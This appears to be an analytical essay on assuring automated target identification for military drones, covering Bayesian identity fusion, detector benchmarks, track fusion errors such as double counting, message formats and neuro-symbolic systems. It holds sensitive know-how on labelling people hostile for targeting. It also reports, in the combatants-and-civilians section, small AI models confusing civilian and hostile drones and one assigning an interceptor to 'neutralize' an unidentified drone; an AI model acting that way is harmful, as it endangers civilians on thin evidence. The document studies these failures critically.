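2. It looks up how probable that report is for each attribute the sensor can distinguish, such as armed or unarmed.
3. It converts these figures into probabilities of the report for classes that all sources share. Bodenmüller uses own, enemy and non-aligned, each divided into civil and military.
4. It multiplies the figures from all sources and applies a prior, which he calls the force mix ratio.
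5. It weighs the result against a table of losses and recommends the identity with the lowest expected loss.

The conversion in step 3 separates what an object is from whose side it is on. For example, a detector might report a rifle in 90 per cent of cases where there is one and 3 per cent where there isn't. If 60 per cent of hostile entities and 3 per cent of the rest have a visible rifle, the detector reports a rifle for 55.2 per cent of hostile entities (0.90 × 0.60 + 0.03 × 0.40) and 5.6 per cent of the others (0.90 × 0.03 + 0.03 × 0.97), which gives a likelihood ratio of about 10.

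A perfect detector would raise the ratio only to 20, because some people who are not hostile also have rifles. In a district where 10 per cent of non-hostile people have rifles, perhaps because shops hire guards, the same imperfect detector has a ratio of 4.7. A rifle report then raises the probability that a person is hostile from 2 per cent to 9 per cent, instead of to 17 per cent. The detector is equally accurate on rifles in both places, so testing rifle detection alone would not reveal the difference.

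Step 5 turns a probability into a label. With some invented losses:

| Label | Loss if the entity is hostile | Loss if it is not |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 0 | 100 |
| Suspect | 10 | 5 |
| Neutral | 50 | 0 |

If the probability that a man is hostile is 38 per cent, the label "hostile" has an expected loss of 62, "neutral" 19 and "suspect" 6.9, so the software recommends "suspect". With this loss table, it recommends "neutral" below about 11 per cent and "hostile" only above about 90 per cent. If a commander halves the loss for a wrong hostile label, the upper threshold falls to 82 per cent. Bodenmüller describes separate loss tables for different situations, such as peace and tension. A man's label can therefore change even if the evidence about him has not, so anyone investigating an error needs to know which table was in use.

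The process also needs care when a neural network supplies the evidence. Bodenmüller feeds the output of image recognition directly into the calculation because it is already a probability distribution over vehicle types. This is correct only if every type had equal weight in training and the network's confidence is accurate. If half the training images showed hostile entities, an output of 91 per cent, or odds of 10 to 1, corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 10. In the example district, a hostile label would then be only 17 per cent likely to be correct. If only one training image in 11 showed a hostile entity, the odds started at 1 to 10, so the same output corresponds to a ratio of 100. An assurer therefore needs the class mix of the training data before using the network's confidence. Even then, the confidence may be wrong, as it was in the Air Force's missile-recognition program.

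Little public evidence shows how well the NATO process works. Stroscher and Schneider's prototype identified aircraft for a German air-defence centre, and they listed ground combat as future work. They report that imprecise priors caused no problem when the sensors were well understood, but that live data did not behave as the specifications suggested. Bodenmüller writes that the results met operators' expectations but that military secrecy prevented him from publishing any of them. NATO's *Identification Data Combining Process* (2009), an edition of STANAG 4162 that NATO has since replaced, has a chapter on "fusion options regarding dependencies" between cues, so a buyer should ask which option a product uses.

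### How well software recognises people and vehicles from the air

All these calculations depend on the quality of the cues. The most relevant recent test of detectors is *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, by Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026). They ran eight families of publicly available detectors on 3,316 video frames of people and vehicles, recorded at military sites in France and Norway. The footage had never been public, so it could not have been in the models' training data.

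The best family, RT-DETR, reached an average precision of nearly 30 per cent. Average precision summarises how many objects a detector finds and how many false ones it reports, across all its confidence settings. It counts a detection only if the predicted box overlaps the real object enough, so the score does not mean that the detector found 30 per cent of the objects. It is still low for a task with only two classes, "person" and "vehicle", in which tanks and family cars counted as the same class.

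Every model struggled with small objects seen from the air. *Experimental validation of UAV search and detection system in real wilderness environment* (2025) gives some of the reasons: people look different from above, they take up few pixels, and the network shrinks the image further as it processes it. If a network halves an image five times, a person 32 pixels tall ends up as a single cell. Liezenga and colleagues also set the image size to 640 by 640 pixels, which would shrink a frame 1,920 pixels wide to a third of its width and a person in it from 30 pixels tall to 10.

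Carried objects are smaller still. If one pixel covers 3 centimetres, a man's shoulders span about 15 pixels and a rifle barrel is less than one pixel wide. The system would have to guess from the way he holds his arms whether he is carrying a rifle.

The European footage is a fair test of open ground but not of a city. Only 654 frames came from the air, all from the French site. The Norwegian footage was filmed from the ground, so comparisons between aerial and ground footage also reflect differences in landscape and climate. Trees and rain partly hid some objects, but the published results are compared only by viewpoint, object size and model size, not by how much of an object was hidden.

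The evidence for night and thermal images is weaker than it first appears. In *Comparative Analysis of Military Detection Using Drone Imagery Across Multiple Visual Spectrums*, Shuvo, Panth and colleagues (2026) trained a small detector on four altered versions of KIIT-MiTA, a set of 1,700 drone images with seven classes, including soldier, tank and vehicle. Under a lenient overlap rule, average precision was 0.70 for the "night vision" version, 0.69 for light fog and blur, 0.68 for "thermal" and 0.60 for greyscale.

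The night images were ordinary pictures with a green tint and more contrast, and the thermal ones were greyscale pictures with artificial colours. A real thermal camera records heat, and recolouring a photograph cannot add that information, so the gap between greyscale and "thermal" must come from something else, such as how the detector was trained. The results are very little evidence of how the detector would perform at night. Even the ranking depends on the measure, since greyscale had the lowest average precision and the highest F1.

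Vision-language models could describe behaviour and context that a detector misses. In *BEDI* (2025), a benchmark for drones, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 77 and 79 per cent on two tasks about the content of aerial images, and GPT-4o scored 65 and 68. Three open models scored between 0.6 and 7 per cent on one of the tasks. Current models probably do better, but a small drone may have to rely on an open model that runs on board.

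*RSLiveBench-UAV* (2026) is a much bigger test, with 35,491 questions for 30 models. All the questions in its main results come from ten scenes, with about 3,500 questions per scene. That is enough to compare models on those scenes, but ten scenes are too few to predict how a model will do in a new city. Some tasks also give the model an image already cropped to the vehicle, so the model doesn't have to find it.

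### Unfamiliar cities

In its 2022 plan, DARPA argues that networks perform poorly in new places because they learn to fit their training data without learning what produced the data, and so cannot generalise beyond its distribution. This claim may be too strong for today's largest models, which have trained on far more varied pictures, but a small drone can't run those models.

Liezenga and colleagues retrained their detectors on VisDrone, a dataset of 10,209 images and 263 videos that drones recorded over Chinese cities and suburbs. Training on aerial views made the models more accurate on the French aerial footage but less accurate on the Norwegian ground footage. The researchers conclude that a capable military system still needs training data from its own domain.

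The team also left VisDrone's labels for bicycles, motorcycles and three-wheelers out of the retraining. A detector trained on many images in which motorcycles count as background will probably learn to ignore them. This did little harm in a test with tanks, cars and vans, but in a city where much of the traffic has two or three wheels, whole groups of entities could be missing from the COP.

Most detectors choose labels from a fixed list. Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues note in *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* that such software classifies an object only if it is in the system's digital library. An object outside the list may get no label or the nearest wrong one.

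A detector that fails in a new place is usually retrained on pictures from there. DARPA points out that retraining does not guarantee that a defect will be removed. Retraining also does not help when the detector correctly identifies a cue but the cue means something different in the new place, as with the armed shop guards. The system needs local estimates of how common each cue is among civilians, and those have to come from people who know the district.

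### Combatants and civilians

There appears to be no public test of how often a detector or vision-language model correctly tells combatants from civilians in aerial pictures of a city. The European test has one class for all people. KIIT-MiTA has a "soldier" class but no civilian class, so it cannot show how often the software mistakes a civilian for a soldier. Neither dataset labels what people are carrying. Armed forces may have run such tests in secret, but a buyer cannot rely on undisclosed results.

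The nearest public evidence concerns drones and comes from *Engagement-Aware Agentic Pursuit-Evasion* (2026), in which three small commercial models that can read images classified approaching drones as hostile or not. The images included three civilian drones, and every model confused civilian and hostile drones at least once. Claude Haiku 4.5 labeled one white quadcopter civilian because of its camera housing and "non-threatening appearance". Gemini 2.5 Flash labeled the same aircraft "antagonistic" because of its quadcopter design and propeller guards. GPT-5 Nano assigned an interceptor to "neutralize" it because the interceptor was close, without identifying whose drone it was. These few examples can't establish an error rate, but they show models treating ordinary features as signs of allegiance. A fluent explanation could persuade an operator that the label rested on real evidence.

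Supporters of automatic identification can fairly point out that people also misidentify targets. A soldier under fire after thirty hours awake may mistake a dark object for a weapon, while software applies the same threshold throughout the night. Bryant's project found that uncertainty in visual and behavioural cues can affect the accuracy of soldiers' decisions and could raise the risk of killing friendly forces. Software that was only as accurate as a rested soldier could save lives when soldiers are exhausted and under fire.

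No one seems to have shown that labels from a vision system help soldiers decide whom to shoot. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues asked participants to decide whether to shoot in simulated battlefield scenes, with and without labels from a commercial vision system. The labels made no significant difference. The scenes were simple and the participants trusted their own eyes, so the experiment doesn't rule out a benefit for exhausted soldiers in confusing scenes. But labels such as "person" and "vehicle" don't distinguish friendly, hostile and neutral targets, so they could hardly have settled whom to shoot.

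Consistency can also make errors worse. Tired soldiers make different mistakes, and one may notice another's. If a network mistakes a certain kind of drill for a rifle, every drone with that software will probably make the same error with every builder in the city who carries one.

The more basic problem is that a person's status depends on conduct and circumstances. A fighter who has surrendered wears the same clothes as he did a minute earlier. A man with a rifle may be a policeman, and an unarmed man with a telephone may be directing mortar fire or making a personal call. Better cameras would help the system detect the rifle and the telephone, but not the purpose of the call. For that, the system would need information about what happened before the drone arrived, or a person would have to find out. The law also has a rule for cases of doubt, which matters when a commander decides how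 the system may be used.

This objection also applies to human observers, since a soldier watching the same video cannot hear the telephone call either. But a soldier can wait, or ask the patrol that passed an hour ago. An identification system could do something similar if it kept such a man labelled "suspect", showed which cues led to that label and listed what further evidence would change it.

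## Combining many sensors into one shared picture

One drone may label a man "suspect" a few seconds before he walks out of its view. A second drone may then see him from another side, and a patrol may report him by radio. The software that combines these reports should show one man on the COP, in roughly the right place, with a label that reflects all the evidence. If it combines them badly, the COP may show two men, attach his label to somebody else, or present a weak suspicion as a near certainty. These errors can occur even when every camera and detector works as specified.

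### From camera to map

Suppose a drone 30 metres up photographs a street, and a detector draws a box around a man in the image. The software then has to work out where on the ground he is standing. This step, called geolocation, uses the drone's position, the camera's direction and either a map of the ground or a measured distance.

Small errors in the camera's angle cause larger position errors at long range. If the man is 30 metres away along flat ground, an error of one degree in the camera's tilt shifts his mapped position by about 1 metre. At 100 metres, the same error shifts it by more than 6 metres, because the camera's line of sight meets the ground at a shallower angle. Any error in the drone's own position adds to this and shifts every position the drone reports in the same direction.

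Ahmed and Frémont (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-Robot Obstacle Detection and Tracking in a Maritime Scenario*, simulated the whole process of detection and tracking, with three drones following five floating containers. Each drone had a stereo camera, which measures distance by comparing two views taken side by side. The detector found nearly every container in its test, but the median position error was between 2.2 and 4.7 metres, depending on the container. A city would probably be harder because buildings can hide people and vehicles as they move.

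The next step, data association, is deciding whether the man already has a track. The software predicts where each tracked entity should be by now and draws a gate, an area around the predicted position within which a new report could plausibly belong to that track. A report inside a gate can update the track, and one outside every gate usually starts a new track.

After a match, the software moves the track part of the way from the prediction towards the report. The usual tool is the Kalman filter, a form of Bayes' rule for positions and speeds. Along a single street, it comes down to this:

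New position = predicted position + K × (reported position − predicted position)

K = variance of the prediction ÷ (variance of the prediction + variance of the report)

The variance is the square of the typical error. Suppose the software predicts that the man is 50 metres from the corner, with an error of 6 metres, and the camera puts him at 60 metres, with an error of 3 metres. K is 36 ÷ (36 + 9), or 0.8, so the track moves 80% of the way to the camera's estimate, to 58 metres. Its error falls to 2.7 metres, which is smaller than the error of either source alone. The calculation assumes that the two errors are independent.

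Drones can combine what they detect in two ways. They can send images or detections to one computer that runs a single filter. *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, a Stanford textbook by Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), calls this the gold standard when bandwidth and computing power permit it. However, it takes a lot of bandwidth, and the shared picture is lost if that computer fails. Alternatively, each drone can keep its own tracks and send summaries for another machine to merge. Ahmed and Frémont's drones send only each container's position and its uncertainty to a surface vessel, which combines them. Poor radio links in a city will often make the second method necessary. The display software then draws a symbol for each merged track.

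### Crowds and buildings

Gammelli and colleagues describe a gate wide enough to keep 99 per cent of correct matches. On a flat map, the gate is a circle whose radius is about three times the position error, so a 10-metre error gives a 30-metre radius. If the example district's 1,250 people and vehicles were spread evenly over 500 by 500 metres, that circle would contain about 14 of them besides the right one. With a 2-metre error, it would contain fewer than one other on average. But people gather in markets and at bus stops, where even the smaller circle may contain several.

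The simplest trackers choose the set of matches with the smallest total distance and commit to it. When two pedestrians cross paths inside each other's gates, these trackers may swap their tracks. More complex trackers can average over all the plausible matches and widen their uncertainty, or keep several possible histories until later frames rule some out. These methods take more computing, and waiting for later frames also delays the picture.

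Appearance helps a tracker tell two men apart if one wears red and the other blue. But from the air, each may be a dozen dark pixels wide, in which case the tracker must rely almost entirely on their movement.

When a man walks behind a building, the sensors produce no reports to match to his track. The software carries the track forward on his last known course and enlarges the gate, the area in which it accepts a new report as his, since he may have stopped or turned around. After 20 seconds at walking pace, he could be up to 28 metres from where he disappeared, in any direction the walls allow. If the software deletes the track too soon, a hostile man reappears as a new entity with no history. Keeping it too long risks matching a passer-by to the track and labelling him hostile. A tester should measure both errors at the same setting.

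### How a wrong label persists

Suppose a man with a 90 per cent probability of being hostile passes close to a shopkeeper with a 2 per cent probability, and there is a 30 per cent chance that the tracker has swapped their tracks. The probability for the first man's track should then drop to 64 per cent, and the probability for the shopkeeper's should rise to 28 per cent. Software that treats the label as a fixed property of the track will still show 90 and 2 per cent.

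Later images will not necessarily correct a swapped label. They update the position every second, but unless the software also rechecks affiliation, a shopkeeper who got someone else's label keeps it. His symbol looks current because its position is, even though the evidence for the label may be an hour old.

Merging tracks causes other errors. When two drones label the same man differently, the software needs a rule for choosing between the labels, and a cautious designer might have it keep the more threatening one. If three drones each wrongly label 0.5 per cent of the district's 980 non-hostile entities as hostile, and their errors are unrelated, that rule raises the number of wrong hostile labels from about 5 to about 15. The software may also merge the tracks of two people walking side by side. When they part, one of them keeps the joint track and its label, and the other starts again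 as an unknown.

### Counting one report twice

In the earlier example, a cue with a likelihood ratio of 10 raised the probability that a man was hostile from 2 per cent to 17 per cent. Suppose the cue is a rifle. One drone sees it and sends the report to two others, and all three pass it to a ground station. If the station treats each copy as a new sighting, it multiplies the odds that he is hostile by 10 three times.

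| Times the station counts the report | Odds | Probability of being hostile |
|---|---|---|
| Once | 10 to 49 | 17% |
| Twice | 100 to 49 | 67% |
| Three times | 1,000 to 49 | 95% |

With the invented losses from the earlier illustration of NATO's process, the software recommends "suspect" at 17 per cent and "hostile" at 95 per cent, so the man's label changes although nobody has seen anything new.

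The answer of 95 per cent would be correct if three drones had seen the rifle separately and their errors were unrelated. The station can tell separate sightings from copies of one sighting, and discard the copies, only if each message identifies the original observation.

It is difficult to avoid counting the same evidence twice once a drone has blended another drone's report into its own track and sent out the result under its own name. The drone that made the original report may even get its own evidence back and treat it as confirmation. Gammelli and colleagues describe a method in which each drone sends only what its latest measurements have added, and the ground station sums the additions. In the standard mathematical model, the result is the same as if the station had received all the raw measurements. The method requires every drone to start from the same estimate and use different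 measurements, and the station must still count each addition only once.

### False precision

Position estimates have the same problem. Suppose two drones each locate the man with an error of 10 metres. If the errors are independent, averaging the estimates reduces the error to 10 ÷ √2, or about 7 metres. But both drones may have corrected their own positions against the same faulty map. In the worst case their estimates are wrong by the same amount in the same direction, and the average is still 10 metres out.

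Covariance intersection is a method for combining estimates when nobody knows how far their errors are related. For two estimates x₁ and x₂ with variances P₁ and P₂, the combined estimate x and its variance P are:

1 ÷ P = ω ÷ P₁ + (1 − ω) ÷ P₂

x = P × (ω × x₁ ÷ P₁ + (1 − ω) × x₂ ÷ P₂)

The software picks the weight ω, between 0 and 1, that minimises the combined uncertainty. If both errors are 10 metres, both variances are 100. The combined variance P is then 100 whatever the weight, so the error stays at 10 metres. *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) works through the same case with variances of 1 and attributes the lost precision to not knowing the correlation.

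Covariance intersection can still improve the position estimate when drones look from different directions. Suppose one drone's error is 5 metres east to west and 20 metres north to south, and the other's is the reverse. Covariance intersection gives a combined error of about 7 metres in both directions, whereas assuming the drones' errors are independent gives just under 5.

According to *State Estimation* (2026), covariance intersection is consistent for any weight, meaning it doesn't understate the error. This holds only if no drone understates its own error. The method can overstate the error, however, because it treats all the estimates as if they were fully correlated. Four drones with independent errors of 10 metres could locate the man to within 5 metres, but covariance intersection would still report 10. It would be better to know which part of the error the drones share. *Dual Approach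 to Inverse Covariance Intersection Fusion* (Ajgl and Straka, 2024) describes fusion with entirely unknown correlation as a mature subject and fusion with partly known correlation as an active research area.

Gates are too wide when the software overestimates the position error and too narrow when it underestimates it. Suppose the software estimates an error of 7 metres when the true error is 10, and a new report gives the man's exact position. A gate meant to reject 1 per cent of correct matches will then reject 10 per cent. Each rejected report may start a second track for the same man, so underestimating the error can add people who do not exist to the COP.

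Testers can catch some overconfidence by checking whether the gaps between the software's predictions and later reports are persistently larger than its claimed errors allow. This check may miss an error that all the drones share, because their reports will agree with one another. To find a shared error, testers need people or vehicles whose true positions come from an independent source.

### How old the information is

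A pedestrian walking at 1.4 metres a second can be 84 metres away after a minute. If the district is 500 metres square and its people and vehicles are evenly spread, about 110 of them are within that distance of the pedestrian's original position. A moving car could have left the district. The label on a minute-old symbol may still be correct, but a soldier looking at that spot will probably see somebody else.

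The position error in a report applies to the moment the camera took the picture, so a display that still shows the same circle of 10 metres radius a minute later is misleading. For a pedestrian, a worst-case rule adds 1.4 metres to the radius for every second since the observation, which gives 94 metres after a minute. Streets and walls may rule out part of that circle.

Late messages cause a related error. If a report arrives after 30 seconds and the software treats it as new, a walking man's symbol jumps back by up to 42 metres. Gammelli and colleagues recommend keeping a short history of each track, inserting the late report at the time of the measurement, and recalculating everything after it. In their example, the history covers one second and the delay is 0.3 seconds. Jamming may delay radio messages for minutes, so the software would need a much longer history. Otherwise, it must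 discard old reports or give them a larger error estimate.

Each entry on the COP should therefore travel with the information that the next user needs to combine it correctly or reject it.

| Information with the entry | What the receiver can do with it |
|---|---|
| Identity of the original observation and sensor | Tell a copy from a second sighting |
| Time of the last position | Work out how far the entity may have moved |
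| Time of the evidence for the label | See that a fresh position carries an old suspicion |
| Position error | Set the gate and give the report the right weight |
| Probability of the label, and the cues behind it | Update the label, or withdraw it if a cue proves false |

The list of cues is useful even after a mission. If engineers discover that a detector mistakes a certain drill for a rifle, they can find and remove every label that relied on that mistake. Without the list, they would have to review all the hostile labels or leave the errors in place.

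### TAK, Delta and Maven

The Team Awareness Kit (TAK) is map software that runs on phones, tablets and computers. Keno and colleagues, who built ANSR's simulator, say military and civilian organisations widely use TAK. They plan to send ANSR's COP to TAK users through a software bridge, so an assurer should find out how much of the drone's information the bridge would preserve.

TAK programs exchange messages in a format called Cursor on Target, as the software guide *message format* explains. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation that works for the US government, developed the format. Butler (2005) describes its design in *The Developer's Guide to Cursor on Target*. Each message describes one object and has only 12 compulsory fields. These include the object's position and height, the errors of both, and three times: when the sender generated the message, when the information becomes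 valid and when it goes stale.

Butler considers coordinates nearly useless without an error figure. A sender that doesn't know the error must enter 9,999,999 metres. The horizontal error figure adds the object's own radius to the uncertainty of its position, so a tank with a radius of 1 metre and an uncertainty of half a metre has an entry of 1.5. Software that uses this figure in a Kalman filter would treat the object's size as uncertainty about its position. The figure represents one standard deviation, so the object may often extend beyond the circle it defines.

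The format includes less information about identity. The affiliation is a single letter within a code for the type of object, such as "h" for hostile, and the basic message has no field for confidence. Butler deliberately left it out because one number would be misleading. For example, he was 98 per cent certain that an object outside his office was a tree, 90 per cent certain that it was an oak and 70 per cent certain that it was a red oak. He suggested adding a separate set of confidence figures when somebody needed them, but nobody had needed them as of 2005.

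A drone that assigns labels automatically needs to send the probability of each label and the cues behind it. In the basic message, a hostile label with a probability of 91 per cent looks the same as one with 99.9 per cent. A developer can add the probability and cues in an optional details section, but this helps only if the receiving software reads and displays them.

The messages also carry little information about their source. Butler deliberately omitted any field for who is involved, because people would use it to make assumptions. He would rather put in the message that a unit has a working laser designator than leave the reader to infer it from the unit's name. That is sensible for equipment, but a fusion program needs each report's source.

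Each object has a unique identifier, usually built from the reporting system's name and its track number. If a drone only relays a message, the identifier and time stay the same, so the receiver can recognise the copy. If the drone sends the information under its own track number, the receiver may mistake one person for two objects, or one sighting for two. The *Cursor-on-Target Message Router User's Guide* (Kristan, Hamalainen and colleagues, 2009) describes optional tags that can help, which are time-stamped "fingerprints" of the systems that have handled a message. These record the message's route, but not necessarily the image its label was based on.

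The stale time depends on the sender, and the published examples vary widely. A sample hostile aircraft in Kristan and colleagues' guide expires after two minutes. A sample hostile ground object in a MITRE presentation (2004) has a position error of 3 metres and a speed of 23.9 metres a second, but expires after 24 hours. At that speed, the object would be 1.4 kilometres away after one minute. The sample only illustrates the format, but it shows that a correctly formatted message can still be useless for locating an object.

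A sender can cancel an entry early by sending a message that is already stale. According to Butler, routine position reports usually travel by UDP, an internet protocol that doesn't confirm delivery. If the cancellation is lost, a false hostile symbol could stay on a screen until its original stale time. A tester can check this by cutting the link just before the sender transmits the cancellation.

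TAK has no single accuracy figure because the accuracy of its picture depends on the data that people and machines send to it. A trial in which friendly soldiers report their own satellite positions would reveal little about how accurate the picture is when the data are a drone's estimates about unknown people.

Ukraine's Delta system puts reports from drones, satellites, ground sensors and people on a shared digital map. With such varied sources, it is especially important to know how each report originated. A drone's report may confirm a resident's message, but the two are not independent if the message prompted the drone's flight and influenced how an analyst read its blurred picture. Ukraine has good reason not to reveal how often Delta is wrong, so a foreign buyer would probably need to run its own trial to find out.

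NDTV reports that the US Maven Smart System takes in data from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, identifies objects and gives potential targets confidence scores. According to NDTV, the system then recommends strike options and ranks courses of action, and a person gives the final approval. NDTV also places Anthropic's language model Claude "at the heart" of the system, without explaining what the model does. This press account doesn't cover how Maven matches tracks or prevents double counting.

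NDTV gives no accuracy figures for Maven. The older figures reported by Military Times cover only how well it recognizes objects in images. They don't measure how many entities appear twice on the map, how far off their positions are, or how many hostile labels are correct. A high confidence score doesn't settle these questions either, since it may concern only what an object is and not whose side it is on.

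### When the link cannot carry video

Gammelli and colleagues note that sending detections and tracks takes the least bandwidth but leaves the receiver least able to correct earlier errors. If a drone mistakes a pipe for a rifle and sends only "armed man" without the video, the ground station cannot discover the mistake by running a better detector.

In its 2026 request on semantically aware ISR, DARPA asks for a drone that would send "semantic packets" containing selected pieces of the image, short tracks, descriptions of changes and some background. The packets would have to contain at least 90 per cent less data than full video while keeping at least 85 per cent of its usefulness for the task. These are targets for future prototypes. DARPA accepted proposals until 23 September 2026 and plans 18 months of work before the main demonstration, so results are unlikely before 2028.

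A 90 per cent cut, the minimum target, is not enough for the worst links. If the original video needs 2,000 kilobits a second, the cut leaves 200, which is twice what DARPA's 100-kilobit test link can carry. On the slowest link in the plan, at 1 kilobit a second, the drone would have to discard 99.95 per cent of the data.

At that speed, even a map without pictures is slow to send. The sample aircraft message in Kristan and colleagues' guide has roughly 300 characters, or 2,400 bits. Sending one such message for each of the district's 1,000 tracks would take 40 minutes without compression.

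The system may be able to send a few pictures. If a small cropped image takes 10,000 bits, sending it over the slowest link takes 10 seconds. Sending one for each of the 68 hostile labels in the earlier example, 49 of which were wrong, would take about 11 minutes. That delay might be acceptable before a commander chooses a target, but a patrol already on the street can't wait that long.

DARPA calls the chain of evidence in each packet a "hard requirement", and the chain should cover the cue, its time and place, and the uncertainty. But DARPA's table of performance measures requires only a confidence figure and a "reason code" as a minimum, and lists compact evidence about place and time as a more ambitious objective. A reason code such as "unusual stop" shows an operator which rule the software applied, but not whether the car really stopped or whether a flat tyre was the cause.

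Because packets contain only selected fragments of the video, the operator also cannot notice a second gunman whom the software missed, as they might with full video. DARPA wants the receiver to be able to audit why the drone suppressed information, which would help with regions that the software evaluated and rejected. For regions it never evaluated, the drone could store the full video for later review and occasionally transmit a randomly chosen piece of the scene. If people keep finding armed men in the random pieces, the selection software is missing them elsewhere too.

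DARPA's plan defers cooperation between drones, including consistent tracks across platforms and the removal of duplicates, to an optional six-month extension after the main 18-month phase. Two prototypes could therefore meet every target in the main phase and still report the same man twice when they fly over the same street.

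## Adding explicit rules and background knowledge to learned perception

A soldier who saw a car drawn inside a wall on the common operating picture (COP), or one man in two streets at once, would know something was wrong. An object detector normally has no such knowledge to check its output against, because it learns from labelled pictures and processes each new picture separately. A neuro-symbolic system adds this knowledge explicitly, in a form that people can read and change.

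### ANSR's hypothesis

In its 2022 plan, DARPA says machine learning has several weaknesses because learned software cannot take in context and background knowledge and treats each set of data as unrelated to the rest. But observations are often related because the same process produced them. If a drone detects a car twice, one second apart, both sightings come from one moving object, and physics limits where the car can appear next.

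ANSR's hypothesis is that software combining learning with explicit knowledge will make fewer errors, work better in new places and provide evidence for assurance. An assurer should test the performance claims separately from the claim about evidence, because a system of readable rules could be easy to check and still fail to identify half its targets.

DARPA cited two early results as reasons for confidence. In one, software learned its control policy as a small, readable program and avoided crashes in an unfamiliar environment. In the other, symbolic reasoning corrected a neural network's estimates of where objects were and which way they faced. Accuracy rose 30 to 40 per cent above the baseline in several cases.

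DARPA proposed "deep" integration, in which training would alternate between adjusting the network and searching for a combination of known building blocks, such as equations or short programs, that reproduces the data. A looser design applies the rules only to the network's output, so they can reject a bad detection but cannot improve the detector. The systems with published results described below essentially use the looser design, so they test only part of what DARPA proposed.

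### How NEUSIS searches

Monash University built *NEUSIS* with ANSR funding. Its simulated drone receives short descriptions of its targets, such as "red SUV", the probability that each search area contains them, and a list of keep-out zones. The software has three parts:

1. **Perception.** A language model writes a short program that breaks the request into steps: find the cars, outline each one, classify its type and colour, follow it between frames and calculate its position. Learned models find, outline and classify the cars, while fixed algorithms do the tracking and geometry. The system stores the program and reuses it for similar requests.
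2. **World model.** This part keeps a running estimate of each car's position, type and colour. It discards detections that break physical rules, such as cars high above the ground or inside walls. It combines the remaining detections by Bayesian filtering, which gives more weight to more certain ones, and reports a car when the probability of a match passes a threshold.
3. **Planning.** A solver chooses which areas to visit and how long to spend in each. A standard route-finding algorithm then plots a path around obstacles and keep-out zones. Inside an area, the drone repeatedly flies to the nearest point it has not yet visited.

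The keep-out zones are the clearest example of how explicit knowledge could help assure a system. The planner excludes forbidden ground from every route, so an engineer can check each planned route against the boundary without estimating a failure rate from thousands of flights. But the check covers only the plan, so a drone could still enter a forbidden zone while trying to follow a correct route if satellite navigation gives it the wrong position.

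### What each part of NEUSIS contributed

*NEUSIS* reports ablations, which are tests of the system with some parts removed or replaced. The baseline used YOLO-World, a detector that accepts text descriptions, and Fields2Cover, a planner that generates back-and-forth sweeps over an area.

| Version | F1 of the final report | Share of targets found |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 4.4 | 29.6% |
| Baseline with the new planner | 6.2 | 31.7% |
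| Baseline with the new perception | 24.4 | 36.2% |
| Baseline with the new perception and world model | 30.6 | 36.3% |
| New perception and planner, no world model | 41.3 | 40.3% |
| Full system | 52.1 | 61.8% |

Adding the world model raised the share of targets found by more than 21 percentage points with the new planner, but barely changed it with the old one. *NEUSIS* explains that on the new planner's routes, the camera views each car from more directions, which gives the world model more evidence to combine. A buyer who adds only a world model to an existing drone might therefore gain much less than the headline result suggests.

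The comparison between the last two versions also slightly overstates the world model's benefit, because the full system had a tracker that the other version lacked. Adding the world model alone raised F1 from 41.3 to 49.3, and then adding the tracker raised it to 52.1.

The largest single gain came from a better geometric method for locating cars. An early version calculated each car's position from the centre of the box around it. That point may fall on a branch in front of the car or on the road behind it, which gives the wrong distance. This version had an F1 of 5.4, about the same as the baseline detector with the new planner. Using all the depth measurements on the car raised F1 to 25.3. Better pretrained models and specially trained classifiers for colour and type then added 16 points.

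The baseline also used the centre of the box, because its detector did not outline cars, so much of the twelvefold improvement in F1 probably came from measuring distance better. A baseline with the same outlining step would have made the test of the hypothesis fairer.

The physical rules helped. A version whose world model applied only those rules, without combining detections over time, found 59.8 per cent of targets. Averaging each car's reported positions lowered this to 58.3 per cent, while Bayesian filtering raised it to 61.8 per cent. Bayesian filtering made a bigger difference to the reports during the flight, which had an F1 of 54.1 with filtering and 44.6 with simple averaging.

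The planner relied on stated probabilities of finding targets in each area. In a test that gave the software perfect detection within 25 metres, a planner that visited the areas in random order found 20.8 per cent of targets. Choosing areas by their probabilities raised this to 43.8 per cent, and optimising the order of visits and the time spent in each area raised it to 53.5 per cent. The new way of sweeping an area added only one more percentage point. The drone's success therefore depends heavily on whoever supplies the probabilities, and faulty intelligence would send it to the wrong areas first.

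Even the full system's final reports had a precision of 59.8 per cent, so about four in ten entries were wrong. The reports correctly located 47.8 per cent of the targets, although the system had found 61.8 per cent at some point during the missions. It probably replaced some correct reports with wrong ones. *NEUSIS* gives averages without error ranges, so small differences between versions may be due to chance.

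These results also do not show whether the software can identify affiliation, because the targets were all coloured cars and the software never had to determine whether a driver was hostile.

### Rule-based flying and landing

*Complex Autonomous UAV Task Execution and Decision-Making With s(CASP)* (Kimbrell, Tudor and colleagues, 2026) uses explicit rules to control a whole task. s(CASP) is a logic programming language that works backwards from a goal, such as delivering a package, to find an action that the rules allow. It also produces a proof listing the rules and facts behind each choice.

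Kimbrell and colleagues' simulated drone completed all five of its tasks: inspecting objects, looking for debris on a building, searching for vehicles in a no-driving zone, spraying garden beds and delivering packages. In a separate test of ten scenarios, the rules correctly classified all ten proposed actions as allowed or not allowed. Reasoning took about 1.3 seconds per decision, which the researchers consider too slow for falling debris or fast vehicles.

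They write that the drone's decisions are "guaranteed to be correct and explainable". The guarantee depends on the facts being right, and in these tests the simulator supplied them directly. The drone never had to recognise anything from a picture, and it never flew outside the simulation. The experiment is decent evidence that the rules can organise a multi-step task, but it doesn't test whether they still work with errors from a real camera.

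In *Human-Inspired Neuro-Symbolic World Modeling and Logic Reasoning*, Qian, Deng and colleagues (2025) present NeuroSymLand, a system that chooses safe landing sites from pictures. A network divides the picture into regions such as grass, water and people. The software then builds a scene graph, a list of the regions and the relations between them, with a probability for each. It applies rules to this graph to reject places that are, for instance, too close to a person. Qian, Deng and colleagues argue that explicit safety rules help with certification and safety cases because people can inspect and test them.

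*NEUROSYMLAND* (Qian, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that its system chose a safe landing site in 61 of 72 simulated scenarios, compared with between 37 and 57 for four other methods. Its four-scenario lead over the runner-up, PEACE, could be due to chance. NeuroSymLand also left less room than PEACE in its tightest successful landings. A fifth of its chosen points were within 28 pixels of an obstacle, while a fifth of PEACE's were within 42 pixels.

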